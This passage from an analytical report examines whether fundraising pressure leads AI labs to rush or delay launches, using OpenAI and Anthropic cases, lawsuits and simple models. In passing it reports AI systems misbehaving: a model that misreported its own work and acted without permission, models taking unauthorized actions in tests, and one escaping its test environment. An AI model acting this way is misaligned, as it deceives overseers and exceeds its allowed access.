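days cut = *a* + *m* × *M* + *r* × *R* + other influences

Here *a* is the lab's usual cut. *M* is 1 if the lab needed to raise money within six months and 0 otherwise. *R* is 1 if managers expected a rival launch within two weeks and 0 otherwise. The estimate of *m* is the effect of needing money, after allowing for competition. Including Google, for which *M* is always 0, would improve the estimate of *r*.

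A lab short of money might also plan less testing from the start, which would leave no difference between planned and actual testing. The study would therefore have to compare total testing time too, ideally for models of similar size and risk. It could also count faults that appeared after launch, but a single fault after a crowded launch day is weak evidence that the timing caused it. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on the same day as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and three days later it fixed a bug that made them worse at understanding images. But it had fixed a small bug of the same kind in GPT-5.4 eight days after launch, when Anthropic had released nothing for more than two weeks.

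Even with this data, losing customers to a rival could both increase a lab's need for money and speed up its launches. The study would be stronger if it could use a change in funding that had nothing to do with the models. For example, a sudden fall in share prices across the market can delay a round while several models are already in testing. If the lab then cut the tests on those models, and Google didn't cut its own, money would be the more likely cause.

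The main difficulty would be finding enough launches. Suppose the number of days cut has a standard deviation of about ten across launches, and needing money adds five days to the average cut. Under a common rule of thumb, a study would need 16 × 10² ÷ 5², or 64, launches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic together made 23 launches between 5 February and 17 November 2026. At that pace, they would take more than four years to make 128, even if half came when money was short.

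Researchers could shorten the wait by including more labs, but only the labs have the planned dates and test records. Researchers would learn more from a few internal schedules from before and after a funding deadline than from another year of public launch dates, particularly if the schedules recorded why a date moved.

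## Which launches were reportedly rushed, and was money the reason?

The best evidence of why a lab chose a launch date comes from people who were there. Most public accounts concern OpenAI. Its employees have talked to reporters, and some of its former leaders have testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit. These people describe several hurried launches, but they usually give competition with a rival as the reason, rather than money.

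### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference began. In July the Washington Post reported, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests into one week.

OpenAI invited staff to a launch party for GPT-4o before it began testing whether the model could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. The tests were the first big trial of OpenAI's preparedness framework, its procedure for such checks. The Post spoke to three people who knew about the tests and feared retaliation if it named them.

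A member of OpenAI's preparedness team said a week was long enough to complete the tests, but he agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its approach. In April he had warned company leaders, including the technology chief Mira Murati, that time would be short. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. His team also rehearsed for several weeks so that it could start testing as soon as the final model arrived. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company had not cut corners and had held back some features for further safety work.

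The fallback plan made the launch safer than the story of the party suggests. But under that plan, OpenAI would have responded to a bad test result by launching a different version on the same date.

Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*, put the testing period at nine days rather than a week, and reported that testers worked 20 hours a day or more. Safety staff asked Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them, but she said this date could not move. According to the article's sources, OpenAI had picked the date to draw attention away from Google and keep people from concluding that Google was pulling ahead.

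OpenAI had not quite finished testing GPT-4o when it launched the model, though early results suggested it was safe. A researcher later found that GPT-4o might pose a "high" risk of persuading people to change their beliefs or behavior, and OpenAI had promised not to release any model with a high risk. OpenAI replied that the later tests were flawed and that the correct rating was "medium". It also said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it launches a model. The Wall Street Journal had already reported parts of this account, which Kahn and colleagues confirmed with several sources of their own.

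Both sides therefore accept that OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a hurry, but disagree about whether the tests were good enough. The Post did not mention fundraising as a motive. Kahn and colleagues wrote that pressure to impress potential investors was behind OpenAI's recent launches in general, but the details they gave about GPT-4o's launch date all concern Google.

### The valuation claim in Raine v. OpenAI

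Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They alleged that the decision to launch GPT-4o without proper safeguards caused their son's death and raised OpenAI's valuation from $86bn to $300bn, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025). OpenAI offered its sympathies and said it was reviewing the lawsuit. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that he expected to prove to a jury that the decision had added hundreds of billions of dollars to the valuation.

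Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, a later version of the lawsuit, also accuses ten investors, listed as "John Doe" because the family cannot yet name them. It alleges that they pressed OpenAI to launch GPT-4o sooner for "financial and/or competitive objectives", knowing that this would cut the tests short. The paragraph that makes this allegation cites no document or witness. If the family proved the allegation, it would be the clearest evidence yet that fundraising changed a launch date.

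The complaint's account of the testing relies heavily on press reports but goes further than the Post and Fortune did. It alleges that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4o later in 2024 and compressed months of planned tests into a week. Neither article mentioned a later date or months of planned tests. The complaint also alleges that Altman personally refused the safety team's request for more time, while Fortune's source said the refusal came from Murati. Both accounts could be true if Altman set the date and Murati defended it.

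Two of the former employees in the complaint are weaker witnesses to the GPT-4o launch than they first appear. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch, but the Post reported that he had been absent since Altman returned as chief executive the previous November. The engineer William Saunders described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates, but he had resigned in February, so he was describing earlier launches.

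OpenAI's valuation figures are accurate, but they don't measure what the early launch was worth. The $300bn post-money valuation from March 2025 includes the $40bn that investors promised in that round, and the October 2024 round added $6.6bn. Excluding both amounts, the rise was about $167bn, not $214bn. OpenAI also released o1 and other products during those months and gained many paying customers.

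The complaint's dates make the claim harder to prove. If OpenAI had launched GPT-4o later in 2024, as the family says it first planned, investors would still have seen the model before they agreed to the $300bn valuation. The early launch could have raised that valuation only by giving OpenAI a few months' head start. It could have mattered more in the October 2024 round, because a November launch would have come after that round.

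More time might not have revealed the fault that the family blames, either. In test results that OpenAI later published, GPT-4o correctly handled 100% of requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but only 73.5% in conversations with several turns. A second week of single-question tests would probably have produced the same score. The rush may be why OpenAI chose the simpler test, but the complaint infers this from the results.

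The case is still in progress. A San Francisco judge coordinated it with 12 similar lawsuits in January 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 by 1 December. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and so isn't subject to the stricter law that covers products. The family could win without proving anything about OpenAI's valuation, because the main legal questions are whether ChatGPT was defective and whether OpenAI was careless. But both sides will have to exchange documents before a trial, and those could include the original launch schedule and any messages from investors.

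Other lawsuits repeat the story without adding much evidence. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the same claim about a single week of tests, quotes the Post's anonymous employee and gives competition as the motive. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI exploited its users' data and safety to raise its market value, which grew from about $17bn to more than $850bn in under four years. Almost any decision OpenAI made in those years came before a large rise in its valuation, so the rise is weak evidence of the motive for any particular launch.

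### o1 and the 2024 funding round

The best evidence of a fundraising motive concerns o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, while trying to raise up to $7bn at a $150bn valuation. Kahn and colleagues published their account on 1 October, a day before OpenAI announced it had raised $6.6bn at a $157bn valuation.

According to one source, Altman pushed to launch o1 almost as soon as OpenAI had trained it, largely because he wanted to show potential investors in the funding round that OpenAI was still ahead of its competitors. Many of the teams under Murati thought o1 was not ready, and some staff considered it unsafe or too inconsistent, but Altman overruled them. OpenAI's post-training team normally makes a model safer and more helpful before launch, but it was still working on o1 weeks after the public could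 use it.

Unlike the lawsuits, this account comes from someone who knew about the launch, and it describes an actual decision. It also closely matches the theory of staged financing. OpenAI showed investors what the model could do before the round closed and left some of the refinement for later. Calling the release a "preview" may have reduced the risk of losing customers, because people expect faults in a preview.

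But the claim about Altman's motive rests on one anonymous source, and Kahn and colleagues don't explain how that person knew what Altman was thinking. Altman may have told his staff that investors were waiting, or the source may have inferred his motive from the fact that a funding round was open, as someone outside the company could have done.

OpenAI said it disagreed with many of the article's descriptions. It provided a statement about o1 from Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, members of its board's safety committee, who said the company had evaluated the model rigorously and delivered it safely. They were responding to the charge that o1 was unsafe. Their statement doesn't settle whether OpenAI released it early to please investors, since a model can pass its safety tests and still be rushed for that reason.

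Kahn and colleagues mention no rival event that set o1's release date the way Google's conference set GPT-4o's, which makes fundraising a more plausible reason for the timing. Rivalry still mattered, because Altman reportedly wanted investors to see that OpenAI was ahead of other labs.

### Shorter tests in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper's eight sources were OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to a ZDNet article that Jikguard reposted as *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). According to City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but some now had less than a week. One current tester called the change reckless.

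The report also described tests on "checkpoints", versions of a model still in development. If a lab changes the model afterwards, the tests may miss a danger in the released version. A former technical employee called this bad practice, according to The Decoder, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. OpenAI has since confirmed that it gives outside groups early checkpoints to test.

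Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI cited automated tests that save time. Automation can explain some of the change, since a computer can run in hours tests that once took people weeks. It explains less well why outside experts, who have to design their own tests and study the answers, should need only days.

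When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed it to the company's updated preparedness framework. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside OpenAI it was hard to tell what safety promises the company had made and whether it had kept them. Employees who say that a launch was or wasn't rushed may therefore know only about the tests they worked on. Complaints about short testing windows were still common in July 2026, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

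City AM linked the shorter tests to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI, and did not mention a funding round. OpenAI had announced its $40bn round less than two weeks before the report appeared. If it had cut the tests only to secure that money, it should have gone back to longer ones afterwards. The dates are too vague to check this, because the eight people described a change that built up over two years. But constant competition or repeated fundraising would explain a lasting change better than a single funding deadline would.

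### The "code red" and GPT-5.2

In a memo on 1 December 2025, Altman told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and to delay other work, including AI agents and advertising. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) described the memo, which The Information had reported first. About two weeks earlier, Google had released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's best model on several measures.

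OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Verge had reported that OpenAI planned to release it later in the month but moved the date forward under pressure from rivals, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*. Some employees reportedly asked for a delay to improve the model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*.

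Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the code red had set the release date. She told reporters that the company had worked on the model for many months (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Business customers had been testing it for several weeks, so a usable version existed before the memo. She said OpenAI releases a model only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety procedures.

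Simo's evidence shows that OpenAI didn't build GPT-5.2 in ten days. This doesn't contradict The Verge, because OpenAI could still have worked on the model for months and then launched it two weeks early. Only the original schedule could confirm whether it did. The label "code red" is little evidence of a rushed launch, because OpenAI had declared several before to focus staff on one goal, according to its research chief, Mark Chen, in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

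The Wall Street Journal wrote that OpenAI might be unable to pay for the computing contracts it had signed if it kept losing ground (quoted in Low, 2025). Keegan put those contracts at $1.4tn in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*. This explains why falling behind Google would be so dangerous for OpenAI, but it is weak evidence that fundraising changed when GPT-5.2 launched.

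The delay to advertising suggests that short-term income was not Altman's main concern. He gave up advertising revenue, at least for a while, to keep ChatGPT's users. A company might do that because users are worth more in the long run, or because investors look at user growth, and it is unclear from the reports which reason applied.

### Evidence from the Musk trial

Musk, who gave OpenAI $38m in its early years, sued it, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. The case went to trial in spring 2026. Musk had founded a competitor, xAI, so both sides had commercial reasons to present OpenAI's history in their own favor.

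The strongest testimony about skipped checks came from Murati, who said in a recorded deposition that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed approval from the deployment safety board, which reviews risky releases, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. The Piedmont Exedra reported that an expert witness called such conduct unacceptable but was answering a hypothetical question and had no knowledge of the launch.

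In another incident, users in India received GPT-4 before the board had reviewed it. That was one reason OpenAI's directors briefly fired Altman in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. A company can skip a review to save time, but also because managers think it unnecessary or don't communicate. Murati's complaint was mainly about Altman's honesty.

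Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company moved from research towards commercial products during her years there. Jan Leike, who led a safety team with Sutskever, had made a similar complaint when he resigned days after the GPT-4o launch, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Both statements describe the company's general priorities, and a lab can favor products because it wants customers, investors or both. Campbell also agreed under questioning that she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, although she called that opinion speculative.

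The trial produced better evidence that OpenAI needed money. OpenAI's lawyers used the depositions of Murati and former director Tasha McCauley to show that the company's leaders thought huge outside investment was necessary, according to The American Bazaar (2026). McCauley also said that the non-profit structure was meant to resist investor pressure, and that she and other directors came to doubt whether they could still oversee the business.

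Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee who had led its work on keeping to its mission, told the court that his shares were worth more than $10m. In Stein's model, managers who expect to sell shares care more about the current price. OpenAI's staff have a lot at stake, which gives them a motive to rush launches, but Achiam's shares don't show that he or anyone else did.

The advisory jury sided with OpenAI. The judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The court was deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so its ruling neither confirms nor refutes the accounts of rushed launches.

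The companies' plans to go public have since given reporters another possible motive for rushed launches. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were making decisions about safety and release dates while both prepared for IPOs. Andrew Freedman, an outside observer who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios he expected the length of any slowdown to depend partly on "market pressures". Axios also listed several senior safety staff who had left OpenAI, including Heidecke and Achiam, but did not connect their departures to the IPO.

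### How the cases compare

| Case | Evidence of haste | Reason given | Evidence of a fundraising motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Strong: OpenAI's own representative called the timing "squeezed" | Google's conference | An allegation in Raine, with no named investor |
| o1, September 2024 | Moderate: accounts from anonymous staff, which OpenAI disputes | Impressing investors with a lead over rivals | One anonymous source |
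| Shorter tests, April 2025 | Strong: eight people, and OpenAI defended its speed | Competition | None, beyond OpenAI's general need for money |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Moderate: anonymous reports that OpenAI moved the date forward | Gemini 3 | Inferred from OpenAI's computing bills |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Moderate: Murati's testimony about a safety review | None | None |

Two of these launches are well documented as rushed, but neither has good evidence of a fundraising motive. The o1 launch is the only one for which someone with inside knowledge says that investors affected the timing. No public document shows a manager moving a launch to help a funding round. This absence is only weak evidence that it didn't happen, because managers have little reason to put such a decision in writing, and reporters can learn about a rival's conference more easily than about an investor's phone call.

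### Why rivalry and fundraising are hard to separate

Because investors choose between labs, a rival's launch can add to the pressure from fundraising. A lab that falls behind may lose customers and also look like a worse investment. Both pressures appear in Kahn and colleagues' account of o1, in which Altman reportedly wanted to convince investors that OpenAI was ahead of its competitors.

An example with invented figures shows the difficulty. Suppose a lab would lose $0.4bn by skipping its last tests, and a rival is about to launch. Waiting would cost the lab $0.25bn in sales. Investors would also think it had fallen behind, which would cut its chance of closing a round by 5 percentage points. With $5bn at stake in the round, that is an expected loss of another $0.25bn. Waiting would therefore cost $0.5bn, more than the $0.4bn lost by skipping the tests, so the lab launches early.

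If the lab had no funding round to close, waiting would cost it only $0.25bn, and it would finish the tests. It would also finish them if it had no rival, because waiting would not lose it sales or investors' confidence. The lab launches early only because it faces both pressures, so neither money nor competition alone explains the decision.

The earlier formula for the days of testing a lab cuts needs another term to allow for this:

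days cut = *a* + *m* × *M* + *r* × *R* + *q* × *M* × *R*

As before, *M* marks a need for money and *R* an expected rival launch. The new term *q* is the extra cut when both are present. In the invented example, *m* and *r* are zero, so *q* accounts for the whole effect. Leaving out *q* would wrongly attribute part of the effect to money alone and part to competition alone.

Three OpenAI launches allow a rough comparison of pressure from rivals and pressure from fundraising. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each came out close to a Google launch, months before OpenAI's next big funding round closed, so competition seems able to rush a launch without an imminent funding deadline. OpenAI released o1 while a round was open, and no particular rival event set the date. But OpenAI needed more money and faced strong competitors throughout, so none of these launches shows what it would have done without one of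 those pressures. Comparable accounts from testers at Google, which doesn't depend on funding rounds, would help separate the two.

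## When did labs that needed money delay a release anyway?

While raising money, OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back models they could have released, which is evidence against the claim that labs must keep launching to stay funded. A delay is stronger evidence the more the lab needed money at the time and the more it expected to lose by waiting.

### Claude in 2022

Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, kept the model in internal safety tests because he worried about the consequences of a release and wanted to avoid starting a race to build more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Amodei concluded that the race had started anyway, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

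Anthropic waited more than six months to release Claude, but only the first three were clearly a choice to hold back. Once ChatGPT was out, holding Claude back could no longer prevent a race. Anthropic spent the next few months testing Claude with a handful of business partners.

Perrigo estimated that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told him the decision was likely right but "not totally clear-cut". In a podcast interview reported by NDTV, Amodei later called it "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

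These estimates assume that Claude would have had something like ChatGPT's success. Anthropic had roughly 50 employees and might not have found enough computing power for millions of users. Amodei may have given up billions, but nobody could have known in advance how much was at stake. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and its popularity surprised even the company's staff.

Anthropic could also afford to wait in the summer of 2022. Perrigo described it as the least well financed of the companies building the most advanced models, but it had raised $580m that April, mostly from the cryptocurrency firm FTX. That was more than the cost of training Claude 3, a more capable model released in 2024, which Amodei later put at between $30m and $300m.

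Anthropic's financial position worsened in November 2022, when FTX, its largest backer, went bankrupt and could no longer provide new money. Google reportedly invested about $300m soon afterwards, before the public could use Claude. Anthropic evidently did not need a public launch to raise that much.

### GPT-4's seven months of testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, the same day Anthropic released Claude. OpenAI said it had spent six months making the model safer and more accurate, with help from more than 50 outside experts.

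OpenAI needed money while it was delaying GPT-4. It reportedly lost about $540m in 2022, and by that autumn it was negotiating with Microsoft over an investment announced in January 2023. OpenAI had still not released GPT-4 when the deal was announced, which suggests that investors did not require a public launch.

Microsoft had little need for a public release because it could judge the model in private. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, later wrote that OpenAI had shown him the model in September 2022 and that it answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice biology questions correctly. A lab seeking money from dozens of investors would find private access harder to arrange.

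OpenAI also had another product to launch while it took care with GPT-4, its best model. It released ChatGPT, which used an older, weaker model, on 30 November 2022. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's leaders had rushed the release partly because they feared a rival would put out a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready.

The wait did OpenAI little visible harm. ChatGPT brought in users and publicity, and no rival released a better model in the meantime. Some members of the public also used GPT-4 before its March release. Microsoft put it into a test version of its Bing search engine in February, and some users in India had it even earlier.

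OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to keep working on GPT-4. It said the finished version was 40% more likely than its predecessor to give factual answers, an improvement that customers would pay for. Seven months of work on the model's answers made it both safer and easier to sell, so we can't tell from the length of the delay which OpenAI cared about more.

### The delayed voice mode

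OpenAI demonstrated a new voice mode when it launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Paying customers began to get the model's text and image features that day, and OpenAI promised them voice within weeks, as Fortune (2024) reported. On 25 June, OpenAI said even a small test group would have to wait another month. The test began on 30 July, and most paying customers got the feature in late September.

OpenAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that it was delaying the release to make the model better at refusing certain content, improve the user experience, and prepare its computers to give millions of people instant spoken replies. The product may not have been ready, since sound had repeatedly cut out during the May demonstration. OpenAI had another reason for care because the actress Scarlett Johansson had complained that one of ChatGPT's existing voices sounded like hers.

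BNN Bloomberg called the delay a possible setback against rivals, and some customers cancelled their subscriptions, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-4o Advanced Voice features*. The direct loss was probably small. If 100,000 people had each cancelled a $20 monthly plan for three months, OpenAI would have lost $6m, about a thousandth of what it raised that October.

OpenAI delayed voice mode even though it was losing billions of dollars a year and would soon need that round. The May demonstration had already shown investors what voice mode could do, so OpenAI had most of the publicity before it finished the product. OpenAI needed money just as much when it released the text version of the same model, GPT-4o. That version was nearly ready, and OpenAI squeezed its safety tests into about a week.

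### The open-weight model in 2025

An open-weight model is one whose numerical parameters anyone can download. Once people have copies, the developer can't withdraw the model or block a user who misuses it. On 31 March 2025, the day it announced its $40bn funding round, OpenAI promised to release an open-weight model.

OpenAI postponed its open-weight model twice. In June Altman gave quality as the reason, saying the researchers had done "something unexpected and quite amazing" and needed longer, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. In July, a week before the new date, he said OpenAI needed more safety tests and didn't know how long they would take. Aidan Clark, who led the research, said of the model, "This one can't be deprecated," meaning that OpenAI couldn't retire it later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight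 model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). The second delay lasted about three weeks, and the total wait was at least five weeks.

OpenAI later gave good evidence that it had used the time for safety work. It published an experiment in which its researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Rivalry may also have played a part. The Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, on the day Altman announced the second delay, and OpenAI would not have wanted to look worse.

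The funding round put little pressure on this launch. OpenAI and its investors had fixed the valuation in March, so a delay couldn't lower it. The largest conditional payment depended on the company's legal structure, and a free model would have brought in little revenue. Investors reportedly put in another $8.3bn on 1 August, before the model's release, and had asked to invest several times that amount.

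### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's need for money was far more pressing in September 2026. It was losing billions of dollars a quarter and negotiating a funding round it hoped would raise $30bn. On 28 September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool in October.

According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two other ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

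Beaumont called this a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the release. Zeff's word fits, because OpenAI moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra and launched it on 17 November. Customers therefore waited two to seven weeks longer for a new top model than OpenAI had planned.

Several other motives could have contributed. A model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a risky one, and business customers would soon have noticed. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Demand for GPT-6 Astra had forced it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A more persistent model might have strained its computers further. Politics may have mattered too, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, after several incidents that summer in which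 AI agents broke into real systems.

Altman had said two weeks earlier that putting more emphasis on safety would carry a cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). OpenAI's run rate was about $50bn a year, or nearly $1bn a week. If the new model would have raised sales by 5%, a seven-week wait cost roughly $0.3bn in lost sales.

There is no clear sign that the cancellation frightened investors, which could have cost OpenAI much more. Investors bought in at a slightly higher valuation in November than they had offered in mid-September, before OpenAI cancelled the model. OpenAI raised less money than it wanted, but AI shares had fallen sharply by then.

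This cancellation is the best counterexample to the claim that labs must keep launching, because OpenAI urgently needed money and had a model ready for a set month. But it kept launching models, releasing GPT-6.1 Sol the day after the cancellation and GPT-6.1 Terra in October, so investors could see that it still had new products to sell.

### Anthropic's delays before and after its IPO

Anthropic paused training some unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, after Claude models took unauthorized actions in security tests, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The company was preparing its IPO at the time. OpenAI had also paused training, after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

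A lab that is raising money can pause training more easily than it can cancel a launch. The models delayed by a pause would not have come out for months anyway, perhaps after the money had arrived. A pause can also free computing power for paying customers, and OpenAI badly needed that capacity.

On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced further delays. News reports differ on what he delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported a six-week delay to a model's release. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported a delay to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, which Anthropic moved from November to January.

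Gangwar's version is more likely. In a passage that Johnson quoted, Amodei described the hold on releases separately. He said Anthropic would resume general release of new frontier models once it had improved its misuse classifiers, the automatic filters that catch dangerous requests, rather than on a set date. Anthropic had also restricted its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

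Amodei called these delays "costly". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. He didn't say how much the latest delays cost, and it is too early to see the effect in the company's sales. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions.

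These delays are weak evidence against release pressure, because Anthropic didn't urgently need money. According to Mowshowitz, it took in $3.9bn more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, before its IPO. The order of events also fits the theory that fundraising pushes labs to release models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 nine days before it priced its shares and announced the hold on new models 12 days after pricing them. But a lab that has just launched its best model also loses less by delaying the next one, whatever its finances.

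The date of the decision would help distinguish between these explanations. If Amodei decided on the delays before 18 November, he risked lowering the share price. If he decided later, the lab already had the investors' money.

There seems to be no equally well-documented case of Mistral or a Chinese lab delaying a finished model close to a funding round or listing. The best-known Chinese delay is by DeepSeek, a lab funded by a hedge fund. DeepSeek reportedly postponed its R2 model in 2025 because it had trouble training on Huawei's chips and its founder wanted a better result.

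| Case | Need for money | Main reason given | Wait | Known or likely cost | Other plausible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2022 | Low at first, higher after FTX failed | Safety tests, avoiding a race | Over 6 months | Perhaps billions, unforeseen | Too little computing power |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | High | Safety and accuracy | 7 months | Little visible | Product quality |
| Voice mode, 2024 | High | Content refusals, user experience, capacity | 1 month for testers, 3 for most subscribers | Some cancelled subscriptions | Complaint about a voice |
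| Open-weight model, 2025 | High, but at a fixed price | Quality, then safety tests | At least 5 weeks | Little revenue at stake | Kimi K2 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Very high | Deception, acting without permission | 2 to 7 weeks until the next top model | Perhaps hundreds of millions | Product quality, computing power, politics |
| Anthropic's hold, November 2026 | Low after the IPO | Weak misuse filters | Still in force | "Costly", no figure | Had just launched Fable 5.2 |

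### What a delay can disprove

A single costly delay by a lab that needed money disproves the claim that such labs must always launch. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra was one, and GPT-4's probably was too. But few people who worry about release pressure need so strong a claim. They can argue that labs delay less often when money is short.

Suppose a lab delays 30% of its launches when it has plenty of cash, and only 15% when it is short. Fundraising would then be halving the lab's willingness to wait, which is a very large effect. Yet over 20 launches made while money was short, the chance of at least one delay would be

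1 − (1 − 0.15)²⁰ = 96%

We should expect to find a few delays whether the financial pressure to release is strong or absent. To measure that pressure, a researcher would have to compare the share of launches that labs delay when they are short of money with the share they delay when they aren't.

The delays also fit the earlier formula, in which a lab launches early if Δ*p* × *L*, the expected gain in funding, exceeds *h*, the expected loss from skipping the tests. The gain was small for the open-weight model because investors had already agreed on the price. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the gain may have been large, but *h* was also large, since another incident that autumn could have driven away OpenAI's customers and led to new regulation. Under this formula, a lab could hold back a model with obvious faults and still rush one whose faults are rare or hard to find.

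Richer companies also delay disappointing models. Meta reportedly postponed its largest Llama 4 model in 2025 because engineers couldn't improve it enough. A delay for poor quality is therefore weak evidence that a lab resisted financial pressure.

The public record also leaves out many delays. Outsiders usually learn of a delay only if the lab had announced a date, as with voice mode and the open-weight model, or if someone inside talks about it. Labs have more reason to publicize a delay for safety than one caused by a mediocre model, so safety is probably overrepresented among the known reasons.

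Secrecy could even make it look as though labs delay fewer launches when they need money. Suppose labs delay one launch in five regardless of their finances, but the public hears about half of those delays when a lab is rich and only a fifth when it is raising money and wants to avoid alarming investors. The public would then hear of delays to 10% of launches by rich labs and 4% of launches by labs raising money. A researcher relying on news reports would wrongly conclude that needing money reduced delays by more than half.

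## Can holding a model back raise a lab's valuation?

A lab could gain from holding a model back if the announcement convinces investors that it leads its rivals. Some critics think Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model.

### The announcement of 7 April

Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that an early version of Mythos Preview would not damage the company's own systems before giving it to staff on 24 February. It had never taken this precaution before. Anthropic described the check in the model's system card, a 244-page report on its abilities and risks.

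On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Eleven launch partners joined, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100m of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

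Anthropic held the model back mainly because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair such flaws before attackers had similar tools. It said it would not release the model generally until it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers, which it would first test on a less capable model.

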